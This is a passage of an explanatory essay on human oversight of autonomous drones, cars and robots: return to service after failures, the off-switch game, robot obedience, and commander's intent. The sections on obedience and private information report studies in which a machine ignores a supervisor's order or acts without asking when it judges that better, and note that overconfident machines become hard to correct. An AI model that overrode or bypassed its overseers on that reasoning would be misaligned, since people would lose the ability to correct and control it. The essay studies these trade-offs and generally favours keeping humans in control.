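Researchers would need to vary both what the message claims and whether the fault is actually fixed to tell helpful messages from merely persuasive ones. A helpful message would increase reliance on the repaired machine and leave people cautious about the faulty one. Mangalindan and colleagues kept the robot's success rate constant, and Webb and colleagues had the robot behave identically for both groups, so neither experiment can distinguish the two kinds of message.

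## Deciding when a failed system may be relied on again

The drivers in the swerving-car experiment regained full trust in the car without any new evidence that it was trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues describe trustworthiness as a system's real competency, given how much authority it has and what its actions could lead to. By that definition, a drone can be trustworthy enough to count vehicles but not to pick out targets.

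Return to service is the decision to let a system that failed operate again, in full or within limits. A supervisor makes a small version of this decision when they resume accepting a drone's vehicle labels without checking them. For an airliner or a fleet of robotaxis, an institution usually decides, because a single operator sees too few cases to know how often the machine fails.

### From stopping the machine to handing back its tasks

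Suppose a drone labels several farm trucks as military vehicles. The first step is to limit the harm by grounding the drone or restricting the function that failed. The supervisor might keep it flying but check every label, much as Waymo suspended only its robotaxis' freeway trips in 2026. A partial restriction makes sense only if people know which function failed.

Engineers then look for the cause. *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), says that being able to trace failures to their root cause is critical. Tracing is easier if a machine always does the same thing in the same state, because engineers can then reproduce the failure. They can feed the recorded video back into the drone's classifier and change one thing at a time, such as the brightness, until the label changes.

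Knowing why a system failed helps operators work out where else it might fail. If dust on the lens blurred the truck, the fault could affect any vehicle in dusty weather and every drone with the same lens. If the classifier was trained on too few images of farm vehicles, it may also misidentify tractors and harvesters in any weather. Cleaning the lens would not fix that problem, but operators might not notice until the drone next flew over a farm.

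After the repair, engineers have to test whether it fixed the original failure and whether it broke anything else. The operators can then hand tasks back to the system in stages. The supervisor might check every label at first, then one in five in clear weather, and later one in five in all weather. Each stage needs a condition for moving on and a condition for going back. It is best to set both in advance, because a supervisor watching six drones may be tempted to check less.

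### How much a run of successes shows

Suppose the repaired drone labels n vehicles correctly in a row. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

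| Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In the Beta model example, 45 successes restored a supervisor's trust to its old level. Judging by those successes alone, the drone could still be mislabelling about one vehicle in 16.

A drone that meets the required standard can easily fail a strict test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. A test planned to allow one error would need about 4,700 trials to give the same confidence.

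For rare and serious failures, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses one failure per 100 million miles as the rate at which a driverless car would be as safe as the average human driver. Under the 3/n rule, showing this would take 300 million miles without a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine road tests with prior knowledge. The assessor states a few beliefs they can defend, and the method gives the lowest level of confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

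The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that someone notices every failure. Fifty video frames of the same truck are closer to one trial than to 50. If the supervisor catches only 60 per cent of wrong labels, the bound rises to 3/(0.6n), or 5/n. After 3,000 labels with no detected error, the supervisor can then conclude only that the error rate is below 1 in 600.

The trials also have to cover the conditions in which the machine failed. If 2 per cent of flights are dusty, 3,000 flights include about 60 dusty ones. Even if all of those succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate in dust would be about 5 per cent.

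### Evidence from before a change

A drone's repaired software has no record yet, because the drone's earlier successes came from the old version. Retraining a classifier on farm trucks also changes how it processes tanks and buses, so it may now mislabel vehicles it used to label correctly. Moving the drone to a new region can also expose it to more of the conditions it handles badly. Hobbs and colleagues note that NASA qualifies a design once for all the units it builds, but only as long as the design does not change.

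Discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it can carry over when a driverless car goes from winter to summer driving in the same city. In the paper's invented example, an assessor is 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving, compared with 14 per cent of winter driving.

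With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor could be at least 84.4 per cent confident that the summer failure rate was no more than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised that minimum confidence to about 89.9 per cent. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more was levelling off.

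Relying on a system after a failure is usually harder to justify than relying on the car in the example, which had never failed and ran the same software in both seasons. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Weather records can support the belief that summer driving is safer, but they can't show that a repaired program has no new faults.

### Restoring autonomy in stages

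A staged return lets people gather evidence while little is at stake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction of the vehicles' chance of operating without failure over a limited period. As a rough illustration, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the drone's error rate at 1 per cent after 300 correct labels. At that rate, the supervisor should expect 0.3 errors in the next 30 labels. After 3,000 correct labels, the next stage can be 300 labels long for the same expected number of errors.

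As autonomy increases, people usually check less, so evidence accumulates more slowly. A supervisor who checks one label in five needs 15,000 labels to get as much evidence as from checking every label in a set of 3,000. The condition for withdrawing autonomy should also depend on the kind of error. If the system labelled another farm truck as military, that would suggest the repair had failed and would justify an immediate return to full checking.

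In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) approach partial autonomy from the operator's side by proposing "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task. If people trust a robot too little for a task, the robot can try to raise their trust, for example with an explanation, or people can take over more of the work so that the task requires less trust. Webb and Hunt also propose warnings to lower trust when a task may be beyond the robot's abilities.

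The team would decide before a mission when the robot's autonomy should change. An unreliable drone near civilians would have to give up some control, while a slow rover mapping an empty building might carry on alone. During the mission, software would estimate people's trust from signs such as how often they overrode the robot and how closely they monitored it.

Webb and Hunt present this as an outline, and their supporting experiment tested only one way to measure trust. It tracked 22 people, each working with two robots in an area of about 200 square metres, and included a deliberate break in communication. Changes in trust, measured by questionnaires before and after, correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Movement might therefore give early warning of falling trust. The experiment did not test whether changing a robot's autonomy in response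 would help the team, and Webb and Hunt say the trust measures need more evidence.

When people lose trust in a robot, lowering its autonomy is safer than sending a message to repair that trust. Lowering autonomy limits the harm if the robot is faulty and loses some efficiency if it is sound. But people must be able to do the extra work, and a supervisor can't steer six drones by hand. As with the chatbot trust monitor, the team also needs separate evidence of the robot's reliability.

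### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the causes and the repairs in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On both flights, wrong data from a single sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control function that pushes the nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Each time the pilots used their trim switches to counter MCAS, it could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

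After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA left the aircraft in service and ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure. This interim measure relied on pilots to recognize the fault and respond in time. A second crash came four months later. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, once data suggested a link between the crashes.

Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares two sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Shutting it down is sensible because two sensors alone can't show which of them is wrong. MCAS can now act only once per event, and it must leave the pilots able to counter it with the control column alone.

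The review also found problems beyond the original fault, including an extremely unlikely computer failure that would have required pilots to act quickly and wiring that broke the rules on physical separation. Boeing changed the design to fix both. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The return to service therefore involved relying less on the pilots, even though they also received more training.

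FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. The number of hours could not have justified the decision, because even 4,000 hours without a failure would have shown, by the 3/n rule, only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,300 hours. The stronger evidence came from knowing the cause and testing for it. For example, the simulator scenarios for airline crews included a sensor that was 40 degrees off and one with an error too small to trigger the new comparison.

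The FAA did not delegate any of the compliance findings to Boeing, and it had the changes reviewed by a board of experts who had played no part in the original certification. It lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020, but airlines had to install the changes and test both sensors on every aircraft, and US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the 737 MAX. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency would also individually inspect each aircraft built during the grounding. These documents are the FAA's account of its own work, and the FAA had also approved the original design.

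### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

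Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. The California DMV (2023) gave two reasons in its order. Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely to such incidents, and Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped and had not told them about the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

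The omission was a separate problem because regulators get much of their evidence from the companies they regulate. If a company reports only half its failures, a clean record of n trips gives a bound on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n, and the regulator rarely knows what share is missing. A software update doesn't fix incomplete reporting. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for an update a month after the crash, Newsday reported, but the suspension order required it to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind both grounds.

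CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reports that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV set no end date for the suspension. In September 2024, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, required Cruise to pay $1.5 million. To get better evidence, it also required the company to report its mileage, the number of vehicles in operation and important software updates, and to meet officials every quarter. Two months later, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

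### Whether only people can make the decision

Machines already do much of the testing. The updated 737 MAX flight computers test some of their own safety switches when they power up and after every landing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that engineers may be able to test a complete system sufficiently if they can automate the tests or simulate conditions realistically. A program could run a repaired drone's classifier on 3,000 varied scenes overnight and restore its authority in the morning if the classifier made no mistakes.

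Someone would still have to decide whether 3,000 scenes were enough. That depends on how much harm an error could do as well as how likely it is. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce a US military table that rates a remote chance of catastrophe as a serious risk, but a remote chance of negligible harm as a low one. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable for counting traffic but far too high for choosing targets.

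The argument that people should be responsible for this decision is stronger than the argument that only people can make it, since software could also weigh these factors, perhaps more consistently than a committee. Whoever accepts the remaining risk exposes others to it and should have to answer for the result. FAA Administrator Steve Dickson flew the 737 MAX in a safety test before signing the order that ended its grounding, and FlightGlobal quoted him as being "100% comfortable with my family flying on" it. Prosecutors could hold Cruise to account for its false report, which they could not have done with its software.

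Accountability gives people a reason to demand good evidence, but it doesn't ensure that they decide well. FAA officials were also answerable for their decision in November 2018 to leave the 737 MAX in service with a revised procedure for its pilots.

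## The argument that missing context justifies an override

A repaired drone can pass every test and still fly the wrong mission. In the flight described at the start, the drone is still looking for vehicles, although headquarters now wants a safe road for civilians. Even if the drone's position estimate and vehicle labels are correct, the supervisor may redirect it. This is a contextual override, which is based on information or purposes that the machine state does not contain.

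The argument for contextual overrides has three premises:

1. A machine chooses the action that scores best on the facts and goals it represents.
2. Some facts and purposes that matter to the choice are missing from the machine state.
3. The operator knows some of them.

The operator can therefore sometimes choose a better action than the machine, but will not necessarily do so. Operators may misjudge what a missing fact implies, take too long to respond, or lack information that the machine has. Justifying an override also requires showing that the benefit of the operator's knowledge outweighs these disadvantages.

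### The broken leg

The best-known example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared the judgement of clinicians with statistical formulas. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, but the formula has no input for a broken leg.

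Meehl still favoured formulas for most predictions of this kind. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a later review of 136 predictions. Formulas and other mechanical rules were clearly more accurate than clinicians in 46 per cent of them, about as accurate in 48 per cent and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6 per cent.

Recht attributes this to how researchers make the comparison. They give the person and the formula the same recorded data and judge both by average accuracy. Cases with identical records cannot be told apart, so the best prediction for them depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. If the only recorded fact is that it is Friday, predicting a cinema visit every week will be right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody using the same record can expect to do better. To beat a good formula, a person needs information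 from outside the record, such as the broken leg.

Someone may also feel that a case is exceptional when it isn't. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they say "this one is different", and ignoring such claims if the formula does better. Suppose a friend of Glotz's declares 20 exceptions in 100 Fridays, but Glotz stays at home on only six of those 20. Following the friend's advice would lower accuracy from 90 to 82 per cent, much as the supervisor's review lowered the accuracy of the drone's classifier. In a yes-or-no prediction like this one, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

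A friend who spoke up only about broken legs would improve the formula's predictions, even if the friend was generally a poor forecaster. Similarly, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) examines whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm an organization can realistically use, a question that is often more relevant than whether people beat the algorithm on average.

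### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument in mathematical form. It models when a robot that tries to do what is best for a person would have a reason to let that person switch it off. The robot is considering an action but is unsure of U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The person knows U because it depends on their own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the person may also have "some key datum" that the robot lacks, so the model can cover missing facts as well.

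A robot that doesn't ask has to rely on the average value of the action, E[U]. It acts if the average is positive and switches off otherwise, which is worth

max(E[U], 0)

Now suppose the robot defers to a person who is informed and rational, meaning that they always choose the better option. The person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

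This is never less than the value of deciding alone, and it is greater whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The reason is that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

For example, suppose the drone proposes to continue along its planned route. There is a 90 per cent chance that the plan is still current, in which case continuing is worth +10. There is a 10 per cent chance that headquarters has changed the mission, in which case continuing is worth −50. Going ahead without asking is worth

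0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

A supervisor who knows about any change would allow the flight in the first case and stop it in the second, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The supervisor's knowledge adds 5 points on average, although it changes the decision only one time in ten.

### Mistakes and delay

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the route is good or bad, deferring is worth

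0.9 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.1 × q × 50 = 9 − 14q

This falls below 4, the value of going ahead, once q exceeds 5/14, or about 0.36. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

The supervisor needs to be more accurate when harmful actions are rarer, as in the earlier case of people reviewing a classifier. The table keeps the values at +10 and −50 and varies only the chance of harm.

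| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Highest q at which deferring is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 5% | 7 | 9.5 | 21% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |

A supervisor may make more mistakes with harmful actions than with good ones, or the reverse, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow for this in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. If the supervisor stops a share d of harmful actions and a share f of good ones, deferring in the original example is worth 4 + 5d − 9f, which is better than acting alone when d is more than 1.8 times f. A supervisor who pressed the switch at random would stop good and harmful actions equally often, so deferring would be worth only 4 − 4d.

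Errors also do less damage if people make them mainly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the person allows an action at

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10, the supervisor would wrongly stop 27 per cent of the good flights but allow fewer than 1 per cent of the bad ones. Deferring would still be worth about 6.5.

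Waiting for an answer also loses the drone points. If each request loses c points, deferring is worth 9 − 14q − c. A supervisor who errs 10 per cent of the time is then worth asking only if c is below 3.6. If only 1 per cent of actions are harmful, even a perfect supervisor isn't worth asking once c exceeds 0.5, because the drone loses points on every request but avoids harm on only one in a hundred. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the original result holds only if asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff.

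Waiting a minute for approval may do little harm if a drone can hover safely, but even a second is too long for a car about to hit someone. Having the operator monitor the machine instead of approving each action avoids the delay but tends to lower d.

### Machines that underestimate what they are missing

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it assigns a realistic probability to being wrong. Software that lacks context may also have no sign that anything is missing. Suppose the drone's software puts the chance of a changed mission at 0.1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, and the supervisor errs 5 per cent of the time. By the software's figures, going ahead is worth 9.94 and deferring is worth 9.49, so the drone goes ahead. With the correct probability, going ahead is worth 4 and deferring is worth 8.3.

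Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a machine that is overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that a machine might also not defer because it may not value learning, or may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

If people may intervene only when the machine's estimate of its uncertainty is high, they will be unable to do so in the cases where that estimate is most wrong. A supervisor who has just heard from headquarters should therefore be able to redirect the drone even when its software reports little uncertainty.

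### Whether a machine should always obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. The robot is meant to bring about the outcome the person wants, but has to learn what that is from the orders. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational, which here means that every order is the best one available.

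If a person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot can serve them better by working out what they want from the whole series of orders than by obeying each one. For example, if a supervisor has routed a drone around villages on 50 flights and then enters a route through a village, they may have mistyped a coordinate. The drone would serve the supervisor better by ignoring that order.

But the supervisor may have learned that the village is empty and its road is the safest way out. One would expect a change in context to produce an order that doesn't fit the earlier ones, and software without the new information can't easily tell such an order from a typing error.

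Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's model left out some of the features that the person cared about. The robot then obeyed less often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Suppose the drone's software compares routes only by time and fuel, and prefers less of both. A route that is slower and burns more fuel will lose under any weighting of the two, so the drone would reject an order to take it, even if the supervisor had chosen it for its paved road. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, because it made the robot more obedient and still let it do better than a robot that obeyed blindly.

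A robot can sometimes detect that its model is incomplete. In one version, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and used them to test its model. If the model could not account for them, the robot went on obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when the model was complete. Milli and colleagues recommended that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers make them err towards obedience in the meantime.

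### When the machine also has private information

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that the best policy sometimes has the robot act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal.

In their main example, an assistant has obtained code to delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, while the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

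| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. The person should refuse if they have version 1.0, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if they have version 2.0, because it is worth +2. With these choices, the average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

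The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The person gives the same answers as before, but version 1.0 users now benefit from legacy code. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75. If the assistant never asked, the average would be at most 0.5, so the person's knowledge still matters.

The assistant could also tell the person which type of code it has. The person would then approve only the two compatible combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine that can communicate everything it has observed can leave every decision to the person.

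Limited communication can instead reduce deference. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which the machine always defers at first but hardly ever does once it can send one additional message. The message makes a better set of outcomes possible, but only if the machine acts alone in most cases. The machine can also defer less when the human knows more. In a variant of the file game, the best assistant always asks a person who knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

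These results don't show that people should welcome a machine that acts without asking. The machine maximizes a payoff someone has written down, and Garber and colleagues caution that this payoff may not capture everything people care about. But the file game does show that an operator with private information can still make a bad override. For example, a drone may be avoiding the road the supervisor wants because its camera has picked up a crater. If there is time, the supervisor should find out why the drone chose its route before overriding it.

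### Adding the missing context to the machine

One reply to the argument is that the operator should give the machine the missing information instead of overriding it. Once somebody enters the new mission into the software, all six drones can apply it to every later decision without relying on the supervisor's attention.

Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, offer some theoretical support for this reply. They compare an algorithm that sees a large, fixed set of facts about each person with a human evaluator who sees fewer facts but can choose them to suit the case. If nobody knows in advance which of the less usual facts matter, the expected benefit of choosing them case by case shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. Under mild conditions, when the aim is accuracy, an algorithm with 90 per cent of the facts beats a person with the best-chosen 10 per cent once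 there are at least 14 facts.

The result can fail if only a few facts matter, or if people already know what a particular fact implies, such as that someone with a broken leg probably won't go to the cinema. Iakovlev and Liang also don't consider cases where the person has information the algorithm can't get. How well the reply works therefore depends on whether the missing context is a fact somebody could record, a fact too rare to model, or a purpose nobody has settled yet.

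Some missing context could be recorded, such as the changed mission, or the version number in the file game, which software could look up for itself. For facts like these, an override is a temporary fix. If supervisors keep overriding a drone because it doesn't have the latest road closures, engineers should connect it to a source of that data. The operator's advantage also shrinks as machines become able to read more kinds of data. Recht notes that Meehl could write in 1986 that computers barely recognized printed characters, whereas language models can now process detailed health records. An override is still useful when news arrives during a flight and changing the route is quicker than updating the software.

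Exceptions can be common as a group even if each kind is too rare to model. Suppose 1,000 kinds of event could each make a drone's plan unsuitable, and each occurs on one flight in 100,000. About 1 per cent of flights will then involve one of them. But in a record of 100,000 flights, about 37 per cent of the kinds will not appear, and most of the others will appear only once or twice. A formula based on past frequencies would therefore contain almost no information about any one kind.

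People can deal with an unfamiliar case by asking questions and using general knowledge. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes how specialist emergency dispatchers do this. If they hear a baby crying during a call about a choking child, they ask whether that baby is the patient. After a road accident they may ask how far away the cyclist landed, or whether the van has a dent. The staff doubted that an algorithm could ask such questions in real time.

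That was an opinion rather than a test result, and the crying is already in the audio. A language model can also work out how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema without data on cinema-goers with broken legs. The operator's advantage is then mainly in noticing the leg or knowing what to ask. Claims about rare events are also the hardest to check, because nobody can build up a record for each kind of event. Organizations can still follow Meehl's advice by counting how often overrides of all kinds turn out to be right, as field studies have tried to do.

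**Purposes not settled until the case arises.** Suppose the drone finds two roads for the civilians, a short one that passes near the fighting and a longer one that crosses a damaged bridge. Headquarters never said which risk it would rather take, because nobody had thought about it, so the drone's software isn't missing any existing fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the general problem to incomplete contracts in economics. Designers can't specify goals in advance that will produce the right behaviour in every situation, just as the parties to a contract can't provide for every event. Commanders can settle some of these choices beforehand by stating the purpose of an operation, but not all of them.

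The formula E[max(U, 0)] doesn't quite fit this case, because it assumes that the person already knows what the action is worth. The drone should defer because someone with the authority to choose has to make the choice. Software could list the risks of each road and might even predict correctly which one headquarters would pick. But if the drone acted on that prediction, nobody would have decided to expose the civilians to that risk. The supervisor may not have the authority to decide either, in which case the right override is to hold the drone and call headquarters. The harm from delay then includes any that occurs while headquarters decides.

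## Commander's intent and what machines can be told of it

Military commanders routinely settle some of these choices beforehand by issuing a commander's intent with an order. This is a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. If headquarters had stated that keeping the civilians away from the fighting came first, the supervisor could have chosen the longer road without calling.

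### Purpose, key tasks and end state

A 2012 US Army manual, quoted in Holder's *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (2017), lists three parts of a statement of commander's intent: the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define the end state. Orders also include the intent of the commander two levels up, so that separate units work towards the same result. Australian doctrine from 2024, discussed in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), lists purpose, method and end state. The Australian doctrine treats the statement as essential to mission command, in which leaders set the goal and the acceptable risk and let subordinates decide how to proceed.

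Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, explain why subordinates need more than a plan. The commander who writes the plan cannot foresee every local situation, and the subordinate who faces one may be out of contact or too busy to describe it. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians working with a computerized expert system, in which the correct solution departed from the prescribed steps in 78 per cent of cases. People can go wrong by following a plan after circumstances have changed, or by adapting it without knowing enough about the wider operation. A statement of intent should help them avoid both errors.

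Commanders must also decide how much freedom to leave subordinates. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave brigade commanders great independence, and once a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. The opposite mistake is to fill the statement of intent with instructions. Holder describes a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues in which subordinates interpreted an intent more consistently, and adapted better, when it ranked priorities such as risk and cost instead of prescribing actions.

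### An order that defeats its purpose

Suppose headquarters wants civilians to leave a valley by bus before dark, and the only road crosses four bridges. It orders the supervisor to have a drone photograph each bridge from a height of 50 metres by 2 p.m. The drone carries out the order exactly. But armed drones have been attacking this road for weeks, and when the people waiting at the second bridge hear a drone overhead, they run into the hills and the buses leave empty.

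The drone's mission file contains the coordinates of the bridges, an altitude, a deadline and the camera settings. With these, the software can plan the shortest flight and detect that the battery is too low to finish it. The file doesn't mention the buses or their passengers. The supervisor knows why headquarters wants the pictures and that local people fear drones, and can guess that headquarters would accept less detailed pictures from 1,500 metres if that kept the passengers on the road.

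Headquarters could add a statement of intent. The purpose would be to get the civilians out of the valley safely. The key tasks would be to check the bridges, keep the road open and bring the buses through. The end state would be that everyone who wants to leave has reached the camp by nightfall. A person reading this would understand that frightening the passengers away counts as failure, although the statement doesn't mention fear or drones. A machine would need general knowledge to make the same inference, and a language model might have enough. The machine would also need permission to prioritize the purpose over the altitude in its orders, which only someone with authority over the mission can give.

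### How well people act on a commander's intent

The argument for leaving intent to people depends on people being able to act on it reliably. Shattuck and Woods tested this with four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from the level above and wrote a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

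An investigator read the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company from completing its task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's wider purpose. In the other, the company finished its task more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the statement of intent contained enough information to guide the response. The battalion commanders said how they would expect each company to respond. The company commanders talked through the same surprises on video, and the battalion commanders watched the videos and judged whether the responses matched their intent.

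| Result | Episodes, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Response matched the intent | 11 |
| Response matched only by coincidence | 3 |
| Battalion commander accepted a substantially different response | 3 |
| Battalion commander saw no match | 15 |

The battalion commanders accepted 17 responses (53 per cent), but only 11 (34 per cent) were real matches. Three were coincidences, in which the company commanders stayed where they were because they had misread the situation rather than because they understood the intent. In the other three, the battalion commanders were satisfied that the company commanders' reasoning was broadly right.

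Successful company commanders first established where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the statement of intent, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement. Some waited for more information, and others kept to their assigned task even when a nearby event threatened the whole operation.

The study covered only 32 episodes. If they were independent, the true match rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 20 to 52 per cent. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because each company commander supplied two episodes. Shattuck and Woods also compared the responses with what the battalion commander wanted, not with what would have worked, so a company commander whose response differed may sometimes have had the better idea.

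The result still sets a modest standard for machines to meet. Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013), in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, argued that commanders trust human crews more easily because crews share their language and education and machines do not. The officers in the experiment shared both, yet Holder notes that some disagreed about what "delay" meant. The length of time the two commanders had worked together made no significant difference either.

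A direct comparison would give a machine the same orders and surprises, then have the battalion commander judge its responses alongside people's without knowing which were which. The low match rate matters most for operators who interpret someone else's intent. A commander who personally supervises a drone already knows the purpose and only has to notice when the drone stops serving it.

### Plays and policies

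Engineers have tried to give machines some of this information through delegation languages, which let a supervisor assign work without controlling every movement. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five kinds of instruction. The examples in the table apply them to the drone in the valley.

| Kind of instruction | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether the bridges can carry buses | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
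| Plan | Photograph bridges 1 to 4 in order | Follow the plan, whatever the outcome |
| Prohibition | Do not fly below 1,000 metres near people | Avoid the action, or report that it can't |
| Requirement | Include a picture of each bridge's supports | Fit it into the plan, or report that it can't |
| Policy | Keeping people on the road is worth more than sharp pictures | Choose the options with the highest value |

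Only the plan requires the drone to keep flying in a way that frightens the passengers. The policy would give the drone a reason to climb if it could predict how people would react.

Miller's Playbook system works like a sports team's book of plays, which lets a coach call a complicated move with one word. In a prototype for unmanned combat aircraft, the commander selects a play such as "Airfield Denial" and enters a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software's definition of this play already includes an approach, an attack and a return. The software works out the remaining details and reports a problem if, for example, the target is too far for the fuel available. The commander can produce a plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify it in much more detail.

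A play saves time because the software already contains most of its content, but the prototype stores tasks without stating their goals. If all the enemy aircraft left the airfield an hour before the attack, the plan would still be feasible, so the planner would report no problem, even though the attack might now be pointless. Miller suggested adding goals to the software's task model so that a commander could ask for a result instead of a mission type.

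Another of Miller's systems represents priorities as numbers. Commanders state in advance how much they value different kinds of message, and the software allocates radio capacity accordingly. A commander might give ordinary weather requests a value of 0.2, but give 0.8 to a reconnaissance task's request for weather data from a particular satellite. The software applies the most specific rule that fits, then combines its value with those set by higher commanders. If a unit's commander assigns 0.9 and the next commander up overrules that with 0.5, the value becomes 0.5. If the most senior commander then assigns 0.7 and chooses to average, the final value is 0.6.

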